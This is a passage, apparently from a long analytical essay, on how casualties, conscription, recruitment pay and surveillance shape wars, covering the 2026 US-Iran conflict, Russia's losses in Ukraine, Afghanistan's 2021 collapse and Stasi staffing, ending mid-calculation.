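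Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Hindustan Times' *Iran war, Israel ties* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as writing, "The reason we lost is the war." Trump agreed that Vance was largely right but said he would have done nothing differently. In a voter poll the article cites, 62% said that using force against Iran had been the wrong decision. The war was crucial to the vote of 34%, compared with 49% for the cost of living and 55% for government corruption. Concerns about the war and the cost of living overlap, because the war had raised fuel prices. Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026) reports that voters worried about affording petrol were more likely to oppose the attack. The war therefore lost Republicans votes, probably in large part because it strained household budgets.

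The war did not end after the election. Trump at first called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in negotiations (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). By December he no longer wanted a deal and was relying on a naval blockade of Iranian ports. CBS News' *Live Updates* of 4 December reported that at least 163 ships had been turned back. Attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz continued, and oil cost over 30% more than before the war. The same page cites an Associated Press report that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had come close to ordering new strikes but held off when he could not get American support. His office called the report false.

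Public disapproval may have pushed Trump towards this quieter kind of war, much as it had pushed Nixon towards bombing. The timing is consistent with this, but Trump also said the blockade was working, and a president might choose a blockade for that reason alone. The new Congress had not yet taken office, so it had not had a chance to use its power over funding.

The public's preferences were also less clear than the headline figures suggest. In the AP-NORC poll, only 23% of people wanted the attacks simply to stop, another 23% wanted them to continue, and three in ten favoured a pause to seek a new ceasefire. Majorities in the Smeltz and El Baz survey called it unacceptable for Iran to keep its enriched uranium, go on developing ballistic missiles or control the strait. When the public dislikes both a war and the likely terms for ending it, a president has a good deal of freedom.

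The public's limited tolerance for casualties may have had most of its effect before the war began. Trump said he would not commit ground forces, and 65% of Americans opposed using troops to overthrow the Iranian government. If he ruled out an invasion because he feared the political damage from thousands of American deaths, the death toll was low because of that limited tolerance. Nobody can measure this effect directly, because the invasion did not happen. It is still the best reason to think that casualties matter more than one would conclude from the Iran polls alone.

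### Conscripts, drones and autonomous weapons

Experiments can test how a single detail of a war affects public support, which polls during a war cannot. A researcher describes the same hypothetical war to randomly chosen groups and changes only that detail, such as who would fight it.

*Drafting Support for War* (2011), by Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, tested how conscription affects support for war. Americans who read that the army would draft soldiers were less willing to support a war than those who read about a volunteer force, a difference Horowitz and Levendusky attribute to self-interest. *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* (2016), by Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen, asked about defending South Korea. A draft lowered support among Democrats, especially if it did nothing to share the burden more equally, but made no clear difference among Republicans.

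In December 1969 the US government drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which it would call up young men for the Vietnam War. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* (2011) used a panel study that had interviewed members of the high-school class of 1965 before and after the lottery. Men whose numbers put them at risk of being drafted became more opposed to the war than men with safe numbers, whether or not they later served. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, so most families now face no such risk.

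Unmanned weapons should increase public support for using force, because they put fewer soldiers at risk. In survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were generally more willing to support an operation with drones than one with ground troops, although the effect varied with the operation's purpose. This supports the worry that unmanned weapons make it easier to start a war, but approval of a single drone strike doesn't show that people would accept months of fighting and higher fuel prices.

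People object more to weapons that choose their own targets. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last had the least support in every country. Support for the six uses overall depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society, and people who favoured military force were also more supportive.

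The survey did not ask people to choose between risking a machine and risking a soldier, and their answers might well have been different if it had. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect American troops. So public discomfort with these weapons may be weakest when a government would most want to use them.

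These results suggest that machines would weaken the constraint by preventing soldiers' deaths, which voters care about. Machines would not make every war popular, however. If they had done the work of every American who died in the war with Iran, 23 families would have been spared a loss, but petrol prices would have been just as high.

### The people this limit does not cover

Fear of losing soldiers protects foreigners only when it prevents an attack altogether. If a government instead attacks in a way that is safer for its own soldiers, foreigners may be worse off. The United States kept bombing Cambodia as American deaths in Vietnam fell, and at least a million Vietnamese, perhaps more than three million, died over the whole war. The Mogadishu battle is remembered for 18 American deaths, but estimates of Somali deaths range from about 300 to more than 1,000.

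Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans would accept the deaths of foreign civilians to spare American soldiers in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents read about an imaginary war with Iran in which the president could order an invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, more than half preferred it and about six in ten said they would approve of its use. Approval was about as high when it would kill two million. People may answer a survey more carelessly than they would judge a real attack, but the results give little reason to expect concern for foreign civilians to replace concern for soldiers.

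People get even less protection when their own government attacks them, because soldiers who fire on unarmed crowds rarely die in large numbers. In Iran's January 2026 crackdown, only about 3% of the dead on HRANA's list belonged to the security forces. Voters can punish a government for its soldiers' deaths only where they can vote it out. Russia's army has lost far more men in Ukraine than the United States lost in Vietnam, but Russians cannot vote their government out.

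## Russia's war in Ukraine: how a state keeps recruiting through very heavy losses

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By the autumn of 2026, at least 490,000 of its soldiers had died there, more than eight times as many as the United States lost in Vietnam. Vladimir Putin's government was still signing up about 1,000 new soldiers a day, most of whom joined for money. Putin has ordered a mass call-up of reservists only once, in September 2022, and has spent heavily to avoid doing it again.

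### Counting the dead

The Russian government keeps its losses secret, so the best figures come from journalists. Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, works with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers to list the dead by name, using relatives' posts, local news and officials' statements. The list had reached 286,000 names by 6 November, according to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026). This is a minimum, because many families never announce a death.

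Mediazona and another independent outlet, Meduza, also used the state register of inheritance cases to estimate how many more men had died than would have in peacetime. Babel's *Russian media calculated how many soldiers the Russian army lost* (2026) reports their estimate of 261,000 dead and about 90,000 missing by the end of 2025, which leaves out men who went missing in the last six months of that year.

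In November 2026, hackers gave journalists records from Rosstat, the state statistics agency, covering nearly every death registered in Russia since 2021. Rosstat denies that the hackers obtained its data, but Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports that the records match the list of names, the inheritance register and published court rulings. The records contain about 490,000 military deaths up to the end of September. UNN's *Russia's losses in the war may have reached 720,000* (2026) reports that 425,000 of these records give combat as the cause. Courts had declared about another 45,000 men dead, and the journalists identified about 20,000 from indirect signs, such as the phrase "shrapnel wound".

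Many deaths take a year or more to reach the register, partly because drones make recovering bodies dangerous. Mediazona and Meduza estimated the unregistered deaths with a method from insurance and epidemiology. For example, if officials have usually registered half of all deaths within a year, and the register shows 50,000 deaths from a year ago, the true number is probably near 100,000. This method gives a total of 700,000 to 720,000 deaths, but it becomes inaccurate if officials start to register deaths faster or slower than before.

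The Russian state has simplified the procedure for declaring a soldier dead. Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares rival estimates of the death toll based on the same leak. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated 670,000 deaths, apparently without allowing for several such changes. iStories estimated 611,000, but left out everyone whom a court had declared dead.

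The highest estimate implies well over 200,000 unregistered deaths. Mediazona has found about 160,000 reports of missing soldiers since 2023, and fewer than 10% of those men later turned up alive, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026). Courts have already declared some of the missing dead, so the estimate must also include many men whom no one has publicly reported missing. That is plausible, but it makes the figure of 490,000 much safer to rely on.

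Anne Keast-Butler, the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in May that nearly 500,000 Russian soldiers had died (Kyiv Independent's *Over 225,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (2026)). In July the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 1.4 million Russians had died or been wounded, compared with 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainians (Kyiv Independent's *Almost 283,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (2026)). Ukraine's General Staff puts Russian casualties above 1.6 million, though it has an interest in reporting a high number.

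### The Soviet war in Afghanistan

The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan between 1979 and 1989. By the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, journalists had confirmed the deaths of more Russian soldiers than that (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Journalists confirm death of 15,100 Russian soldiers in one year of war*, 2023). Yet Rafael Reuveny and Aseem Prakash argue in *The Afghanistan War and the Breakdown of the Soviet Union* (1999) that the Afghan war did lasting political damage by discrediting the army and encouraging the non-Russian republics to seek independence.

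For years, the Soviet public knew little about the war in Afghanistan. Bodies came home in sealed zinc coffins, and newspapers described soldiers building schools. Open criticism spread only after Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship in the later 1980s, when he already wanted to withdraw. Public anger may therefore have had less effect on the decision to end the war than on what people later thought of the army and the Party. Most of the soldiers were conscripts, so any family with an 18-year-old son had reason to worry.

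Putin has tightened censorship and tried to keep conscripts away from the fighting. A March 2022 law allows up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, was sentenced to seven years for criticising the war at a council meeting. UA.News reports in *Researchers identify more than 285,000 dead Russian servicemen* that a court in Yaroslavl gave a man 14 years for treason after he allegedly sent Ukrainian intelligence a video of military burials.

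### The mobilisation of September 2022

In March 2022 Putin promised that neither conscripts nor reservists would fight. By September his army was short of men, and Ukraine was counterattacking around Kharkiv and Kherson. On 21 September he announced a "partial mobilisation", which called up 300,000 reservists.

Hundreds of thousands of men left the country. Tsybulska (2026) recalls the queues at Verkhny Lars, the land crossing into Georgia. Kazakhstan counted about 200,000 Russians entering within two weeks, though many soon travelled on. Putin's approval fell from 83% in August to 77% in September, according to the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster. In surveys by FOM, a pollster that works for the Kremlin, the share of people who described those around them as anxious doubled to about 70%.

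Still, the army got its soldiers and the front stabilised. Police broke up the protests, and Putin's approval recovered within months. He has never formally ended the mobilisation decree, which also stops many volunteers from freely leaving the army when their one-year contracts end.

### What a recruit is worth

Since 2022 Russia has recruited mainly by offering signing bonuses, high pay and large payments to the families of the dead. It also cancels recruits' debts of up to 10 million rubles. Suppose a man joins from a poor region where average pay is about 70,000 rubles a month, or 840,000 a year. Antena 3's *Recrutările în armata lui Putin scad cu 11%* puts the average regional bonus at 2.4 million rubles, about €27,000, and the federal government adds 400,000. The monthly pay and the death payment below are round figures.

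| Payment | Rubles | Years of average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses | 2.8 million | 3.3 |
| Twelve months at 210,000 | 2.5 million | 3.0 |
| First-year total | 5.3 million | 6.3 |
| Federal payments to his family if he dies | about 12 million | 14 |

The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calls this system "deathonomics", because a man from a poor town may bring his family more money by dying at the front than by working until he retires. But his family cannot claim the death payment until the state recognises that he is dead.

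At 1,000 recruits a day, bonuses of 2.8 million rubles each cost about 1 trillion rubles a year. Paying the 700,000 soldiers Putin has said are in the war zone costs another 1.8 trillion a year. Payments for 108,000 deaths a year would add 1.3 trillion. The total of roughly 4 trillion rubles equals about 9% of planned federal spending for 2026, although regional governments pay most of the bonuses.

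Janis Kluge, an economist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, extrapolated the figure for deaths from payments in 17 regions. CEPA (2026) gives a lower average for the regional bonus, 1.8 to 1.9 million rubles, which would reduce the estimate of yearly spending on bonuses to about 800 billion rubles.

### Who goes to the front

In August the named list of Russian dead contained about 242,700 people, including 88,600 volunteers, 26,600 prisoners and 20,000 mobilised men (Basmat, 2026, *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*). The dead come disproportionately from poorer regions and ethnic minorities. This probably limits the political effect of the losses, as Gartner and Segura's work on Vietnam would suggest, because well-off families in Moscow are less likely to know a dead soldier. But the losses are now too large to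 go unnoticed everywhere. In 2025 the war killed more Russian men aged 18 to 24 than any other recorded cause (Zoria, 2026, *Leaked data from Russia's statistics agency show at least 490,000 Russian war*).

Russia has replaced some of its losses with foreigners. One analysis of the leaked records found 6,947 foreign dead, mostly from Central Asia (Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026)). North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to help retake Russia's Kursk region, which Ukraine had entered in August 2024.

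Mediazona's list of confirmed deaths includes very few conscripts, about 350, most of whom died after the Ukrainian attack on Kursk. Officers press many conscripts to sign contracts, which legally allow the army to send them to Ukraine. At least 668 who signed during their compulsory service have died. Even so, the government has tried to keep the public from associating conscripts with deaths in the war.

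### The Wagner mutiny

Wagner, a private military company run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, was the first to recruit prisoners in large numbers. From the summer of 2022, Prigozhin toured prison colonies and offered a pardon to anyone who survived six months at the front. Western officials estimated that tens of thousands accepted. Many died in the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. Putin later said the state had paid Wagner's men about 86 billion rubles in a year.

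In June 2023 the defence ministry told all such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On the night of 23 June he sent his men into the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, where they occupied a headquarters that helped direct the war. Another column drove towards Moscow and shot down several aircraft. It was roughly 200 kilometres from the capital when Prigozhin accepted a deal arranged by Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus.

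Putin had called the mutiny treason that morning, but by evening his government had agreed to drop the charges. Two months later Prigozhin died in a plane crash that Western officials suspected was an assassination.

Hardly any regular units joined the mutiny, but few tried to stop it. Most officers seem to have waited to see which side would win, much as Singh's theory of coups predicts. Putin had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and hundreds of thousands of troops in Ukraine, but for several hours he could not get enough soldiers to block a motorway. He had armed and paid a separate force because he needed its men, and that force became the most serious threat to his rule in two decades.

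Prigozhin's mutiny is weaker evidence that heavy losses turn soldiers against a ruler. He complained that commanders wasted his men's lives, but he had himself sent prisoners into assaults that killed many of them, and he rebelled only when he was about to lose his company.

### Strain in 2026

In *Federal budget data shows 71,216 new contract soldiers in Q1 2026*, Kluge (2026) estimates recruitment by dividing government spending on bonuses by the bonus each recruit receives. In the first quarter of 2026, the government spent 28.5 billion rubles on federal bonuses of 400,000 rubles each, which implies 71,216 recruits, down from 89,601 a year earlier.

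Recruitment later returned to about 1,000 a day. Kluge counts 297,000 new contracts in the first ten months of 2026, 11% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The defence ministry claimed 365,000 by 18 November, while Kluge's estimate was 315,000. The ministry's target for the year was 409,000 (Defence24's *They’re losing more than they’re recruiting* (2026)).

The army is getting fewer men for more money. The average regional bonus has risen by about 60% since early 2025, and many regions can't afford it. Their combined deficit more than tripled in 2025, to 1.48 trillion rubles, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *From trench to grave* (2026). Most regions that had cut bonuses late that year raised them again in 2026, but at least nine made cuts in October. Mordovia, a poor region southeast of Moscow, cut its bonus from 3 million rubles on 18 August to 800,000 by 15 September (Infobae's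 *Rusia pierde más tropas de las que recluta* (2026)). At least ten regions have reduced payments to the families of the dead.

Officials have made up some of the shortfall by force. *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers* (Eckel, 2026) reports that in September, men in civilian clothes seized Aleksandr Glebov, a 63-year-old pastry chef, in Penza and drove him to a recruiting station, where he signed a contract under pressure. By the next morning he was 600 kilometres away, on his way to a staging area for the war. Kluge told Eckel that the Kremlin had set quotas for governors and mayors, who didn't care how recruiters filled them, but had not planned the coercion centrally.

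Russia's regions also pay people who bring in recruits, and these payments more than doubled in a year, from 358 million to 802 million rubles a month (Re: Russia (2026)). The science minister reportedly told universities to get at least 2% of their students to sign up (Re: Russia (2026)).

Russia has also tightened conscription. Since January 2026, draft boards have been able to examine and summon men throughout the year instead of in two seasons. Electronic summonses make it harder for men to avoid the draft by staying away from home, and the state can bar men who ignore a summons from leaving the country. Conscripts still serve only a year and are not supposed to fight abroad, but a larger pool gives recruiters more young men to pressure into signing contracts.

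It is less clear whether the army is shrinking. Ukraine counted 54,000 Russian casualties in October, more than the 34,000 new contracts, but some of the wounded will return to duty. In the spring, Kluge thought recruitment might have slowed because the army had enough men, but he considered a shortage more likely, since regions were still raising bonuses and pressuring people to sign.

### What Russians tell pollsters

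Levada polls have usually found that more than 70% of Russians support their army's actions in Ukraine. Some of them probably say so only because Russia imprisons critics of the war. In *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* (2022), Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub estimated how many. They gave some respondents a list of political items and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Others received the same list with the war added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who support the war, without anyone revealing an individual answer. That share was 53%, compared with 68% when the researchers asked directly.

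This method may exaggerate the amount of hidden dissent. Timothy Frye and colleagues, who had used it to study Putin's popularity, later warned that a longer list can lead people to report fewer items even when they have nothing to hide. The true level of support is uncertain by perhaps 15 percentage points. Changes over time are more informative. The polls shifted after the shock of mobilisation in 2022, so respondents weren't simply repeating a fixed official answer. By August 2025 about two-thirds told Levada that they preferred peace talks to more fighting, but Putin could ignore that preference.

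### Whether an autocracy has a casualty limit

Russia has kept fighting through losses that would probably have forced any American president to end a war. It recruited more than 400,000 people a year from 2023 to 2025, and Putin could call up hundreds of thousands more by decree. When he did so in 2022, no uprising followed.

But Putin's government behaves as though another call-up would be dangerous. In June, Meduza's *‘Something could start as early as October’* (2026) reported that officials were considering a call-up after September's parliamentary elections. Officials denied such plans nearly two dozen times before the vote, and by late November Putin had not announced a call-up. He could order reservists to the front without paying them signing bonuses, but the state was instead spending about a trillion rubles a year on bonuses.

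Russia may have reasons besides fear of the public to avoid a mass call-up. It is short of workers, and a call-up would take men from factories and drive others abroad. Dara Massicot, an expert on the Russian military, told Eckel that the army did not need men as urgently as it had in the summer of 2022. Bonuses may also have risen because civilian wages rose and people learned how dangerous the front was.

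These explanations don't account for the care the government takes over conscripts, or for its repeated denials before an election that Putin's party was certain to win. The government seems to believe that Russians will tolerate enormous losses among men who signed up for money, but far fewer among men it compels to go. How many casualties Russians will tolerate therefore depends partly on how much the state can pay recruits. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that without more recruits or a new mobilisation, Russia's forces will start to wear out and its offensive could stop.

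## Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021: why superior force did not give control

An army can replace its dead, as Russia has done in Ukraine, and still fail to control the country it is fighting in. In late 2001 the United States and its allies took about two months to overthrow Afghanistan's Taliban government, which had sheltered the planners of the September 11 attacks. They then fought the Taliban as an insurgency for almost twenty years. They had jets, armed drones and satellites, while the Taliban fought mostly with rifles, machine guns and homemade bombs. The Taliban still retook the country in August 2021.

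### The forces and what they cost

The foreign force was at its largest in 2011. The Afghan figures below are official strengths, and the Taliban figures are estimates.

| | 2011 | Mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops | about 130,000 | almost none, after roughly 10,000 left from May |
| Afghan soldiers and police, on paper | about 300,000 | about 300,000 |
| Taliban fighters | 25,000 to 35,000 | about 75,000 |
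| Foreign and government personnel per Taliban fighter | 12 to 17 | 4 |

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US watchdog for spending there, investigated the defeat for Congress. According to its 2023 report, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, the United States put nearly $90 billion into the Afghan forces and gave them over 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the whole war cost the United States about $2.3 trillion, including interest on war debt and care for veterans.

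On 1 August 2021 Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, announced a plan to turn the war around within six months. In the ten days from 6 August, the Taliban captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces. Ghani fled on 15 August, by which time six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The American broadcaster VOA wrote that the Afghan forces crumbled without significant resistance. That fairly describes most of the last days, but about 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died during the war.

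### Why the Afghan army collapsed

Many of the 300,000 did not exist. Officers kept "ghost soldiers" on the rolls to siphon off money, a problem the military news site Task & Purpose calls well documented. SIGAR reports that the American-funded payroll system could not keep out fictitious records. Khalid Payenda, who was finance minister until days before the collapse, later claimed that most of the 300,000 were ghosts. Nobody can check his claim now, but if even a third were ghosts, the government had fewer than three men for each Taliban fighter.

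The soldiers who did exist depended on American help because the United States had built an army like its own, which needed air support, skilled mechanics and professional officers. In 2019 American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes, the most since at least 2009, and Afghan officials said their troops were regaining territory. The strikes fell sharply after February 2020, when the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, to withdraw all its troops and contractors.

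American planners did not expect the Afghan air force to manage alone until at least 2030, but in May 2021 the United States began withdrawing the contractors who maintained the force's aircraft. The Afghan army could not move supplies by road fast enough, so it relied on those aircraft, and units ran short of ammunition, food and water.

The Doha agreement also damaged morale. The United States had excluded the Afghan government from the talks, then pressed it to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army in Helmand province, told SIGAR that the average soldier switched to "survival mode" and became open to other offers. The Taliban offered cash and amnesty to men who had often gone unpaid for months. In most districts, local officials, elders and commanders negotiated a surrender.

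The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group that SIGAR quotes, observed that many Afghan fighters continue only while they are paid and believe they can win, much as Hume said of guards. Each surrender gave the remaining units another reason to expect defeat, as in Singh's theory of coups. American military and intelligence agencies overestimated how long the Afghan army would last partly because they had no good measure of its will to fight.

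The Pentagon and the State Department declined to answer most of SIGAR's questions, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reason to blame Washington. But some of them blamed their own side. "Nobody wanted to die for Ghani," said a former interior minister. American firepower had protected the government for years without giving soldiers much reason to defend it. That protection may also have made Ghani complacent. American forces had helped save the cities of Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018, and he seems to have expected them to do so again.

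### Twenty per thousand

Perhaps the coalition simply had too few troops. The usual measure is the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the size of a force should depend on the population and not on the number of guerrillas, because most of the work consists of guarding and controlling residents. He added up the soldiers and police in past operations:

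- American police forces had 2.3 officers per 1,000 people.
- India had 5.7 per 1,000 in Punjab, where it was fighting Sikh militants.
- Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952, and about the same in Northern Ireland.

Military writers usually cite 20 as the minimum. Afghanistan had about 30 million people in 2011, so it would have needed

30,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 20 = 600,000.

The coalition and the Afghan government together had about 430,000 troops, or 14 per 1,000 people, if every Afghan soldier on the rolls existed. Foreign governments would have had to more than double their own force to make up the difference. That force had also started very small. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) put it at 0.5 troops per 1,000 Afghans in October 2003, compared with 6 foreign troops per 1,000 Iraqis.

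But the evidence for the threshold is weak. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and Britain's use of 20 per 1,000 in Malaya does not show that 15 would have failed. *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford, 2016) describes how the American military adopted the number in its doctrine and later dropped it. The Army endorsed it in its 2006 manual, but the 2009 joint manual left it out, and the 2013 and 2014 revisions contained no such benchmarks.

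Later studies used many more cases but disagreed:

- The Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon, studied 41 conflicts and found that 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 people in the contested area went with a 50–60% chance of success. It had first rescored the outcomes of several cases.
- The Center for Army Analysis put the minimum at only 2.8 per 1,000, rising with the level of violence.
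- Jeffrey Friedman studied 171 insurgencies and found no support for a threshold of 20. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 raised the chance of success by less than 15 percent.

The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) lists three more studies that found no meaningful link between troop density and outcome. These results could understate the value of troops, because governments tend to send more to the wars that are going worst. Still, nobody has shown that 600,000 troops would have been enough in Afghanistan, and the Taliban seized a country of about 40 million people with roughly two fighters per 1,000 inhabitants.

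### Knowing whom to target

Soldiers can use superior weapons against insurgents only if they know who the insurgents are. Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), calls this the identification problem. Suppose 20 of a district's 1,000 men are insurgents, and soldiers correctly identify 90% of them but also mistake 10% of the other men for insurgents. The soldiers would detain 18 insurgents and 98 other men, so about five in six detainees would be innocent. Lowering that proportion would take more accurate information, which the residents have, rather than extra soldiers or better guns.

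A farmer who informs on a Taliban commander needs protection long after the patrol has left. If the army comes by day and the Taliban come at night, he is safer saying nothing. Kalyvas argues that people inform mainly where one side is strong enough to protect them, and that many do so to settle private quarrels. In *No Good Men Among the Living* (2014), the journalist Anand Gopal describes such quarrels in southern Afghanistan, where local strongmen told American forces that their rivals were Taliban. The raids that followed drove some people who had accepted the new government to join the insurgency.

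Kalyvas also argues that indiscriminate violence usually backfires, because people gain no safety by cooperating with an army that may bomb their village anyway. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in 204 Afghan villages for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). They found that harm by foreign troops lowered support for those troops and raised support for the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban did much less to shift support toward the foreign troops. Harming civilians therefore hurt the coalition more than it hurt the Taliban, at least in the mostly Pashtun areas surveyed, where the Taliban recruited most of their men.

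Automated surveillance can supply some information without residents' consent, but the coalition still needed people to tell it what they knew. The Taliban had an advantage in getting this kind of information because they recruited through personal contacts, and fighters often served with brothers and cousins. When the Doha agreement ended most American strikes and night raids, residents of Taliban-held parts of Wardak province told a journalist they were relieved. People in government-held areas faced at least as much danger as before.

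### Whether machines make armies worse at this

A mechanised army may learn less from the people around it. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated the insurgents in about 81% of cases before the First World War, but only 40% after it. For other states, the figure fell from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson blame the way modern armies supply themselves. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, requisitioned or looted food from local people, so they had to deal constantly with the population and learned who had power and who was feuding with whom. Mechanised armies bring their own fuel and food, and many of their soldiers are busy driving and repairing vehicles.

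The study measures mechanisation by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in a state's armed forces the year before a war. In wars after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanised group cut a state's expected chance of victory by about half, but the margin of error for that reduction runs from 7% to 89%. Since 1945, states that deployed more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103.

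Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle for every 68 soldiers and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers. Its larger task force averaged 169 patrols a day, and its soldiers mostly stayed in their vehicles. The 101st was more successful even though it had only about 3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 5 in the 4th, which is evidence against relying on force ratios.

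This comparison is suggestive at best. Much of the 101st's area was Kurdish and friendly to the Americans. In November 2004, months after a much smaller force replaced the division, insurgents overran police stations across Mosul, the largest city in that area. The 101st also had 161 helicopters to the 4th's 96, so counting helicopters makes the 101st look more mechanised.

Other researchers dispute the general finding. In *It's All the Rage* (2010), Smith and Toronto deny that mechanisation explains the outcomes of these wars. Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser, in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (2017), found that civil wars tended to be shorter when governments combined armoured vehicles with aircraft, though a shorter war is not always a victory. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units that replaced one another in Iraq. The Irregular Warfare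 Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* presents their conclusion that mechanisation alone is too narrow an explanation and that researchers also need to consider how commanders use their forces.

Two of Lyall and Wilson's other results fit Afghanistan at least as well. A foreign occupier's chance of victory was about 59% lower than that of a government fighting at home. The state's chance was 87% lower when insurgents had both outside aid and a refuge across a border than when they had neither, and the Taliban had both in Pakistan.

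### Chechnya and Sri Lanka

A harsher explanation is that Western armies lost because they would not kill enough people. Russia and Sri Lanka each ended an insurgency with methods that NATO had ruled out.

Russia lost its first war against Chechen separatists in 1996, even though it had bombed their capital, Grozny, to ruins. In 1999 it invaded again, shelled the city and rounded up men in sweeps from which many never returned. It declared the operation over in 2009. Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compares villages that Russian artillery shelled, often almost at random, with similar villages it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, the opposite of what Kalyvas would predict.

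Besides shelling Chechnya, Russia gave power there to Akhmad Kadyrov, a cleric who had sided with the rebels in the first war, and later to his son Ramzan. Their militias included many former rebels, who knew the villages and threatened fighters' families. In *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Lyall found that sweeps by Chechens reduced later attacks by about 40% more than sweeps by Russians did. In return, Moscow paid most of Chechnya's budget and let Ramzan Kadyrov build what amounted to a private army.

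In May 2009, Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, who had fought for a separate state for 26 years. In the final months it shelled areas where it had told civilians to shelter, while the Tigers shot people who tried to leave. A UN panel later found that up to 40,000 civilians may have died, a figure the government rejected. The Tigers held territory and fought along a front line, and the army finally trapped them against the sea. This made it much easier to tell fighters from civilians. To find Tigers who were still hidden among civilians, the army detained nearly 300,000 Tamil civilians in camps.

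These cases show that brutality can work, but it has often failed. According to a passage quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Don't listen to the calls for more killing in the WOT* (2017), colonial and later armies displaced entire populations, killed at least ten times as many people as they lost, and were still defeated. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign armies that relied on coercion needed more troops per inhabitant than those that tried to win people over.

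If restraint were the main reason for defeat, dictatorships would do much better than democracies. Lyall and Wilson found only a weak link between democracy and defeat, in wars since 1945, and no significant disadvantage for stable democracies.

The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan with far less restraint than NATO. It bombed villages and irrigation systems, and the war drove more than five million people abroad and killed perhaps a million. The Soviet army still failed to defeat the insurgents, who had American weapons and refuges in Pakistan. The government it left behind lasted three years, until Moscow stopped paying for it.

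Western governments limited their use of force, and more killing might have suppressed the Taliban in some districts. But it would not have closed the Pakistani border or made Afghan soldiers willing to die for Ghani. Russia and Sri Lanka were also fighting over land they meant to keep, while the United States wanted an Afghan government that could survive on its own. Most Americans no longer thought the war was worth fighting.

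## East Germany and Xinjiang: how many people it takes to watch a population

American soldiers in Afghanistan often could not tell who the insurgents were, because residents had little reason to say. A government has more time to watch its own people and can pressure them to report on one another. East Germany did this with paper files and an enormous staff. China's government later used cameras, phones and software to watch Xinjiang, a region in the country's northwest, but it also needed an enormous staff.

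### The Stasi's labour

East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 180,000 informers in 1989. These figures come from the Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching notes from Germany's federal archives. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives a slightly higher estimate of 189,000 informers. The country had about 16.4 million people, so there was one employee for every

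16,400,000 ÷ 91,000 ≈ 180 inhabitants,

and one employee or informer for every

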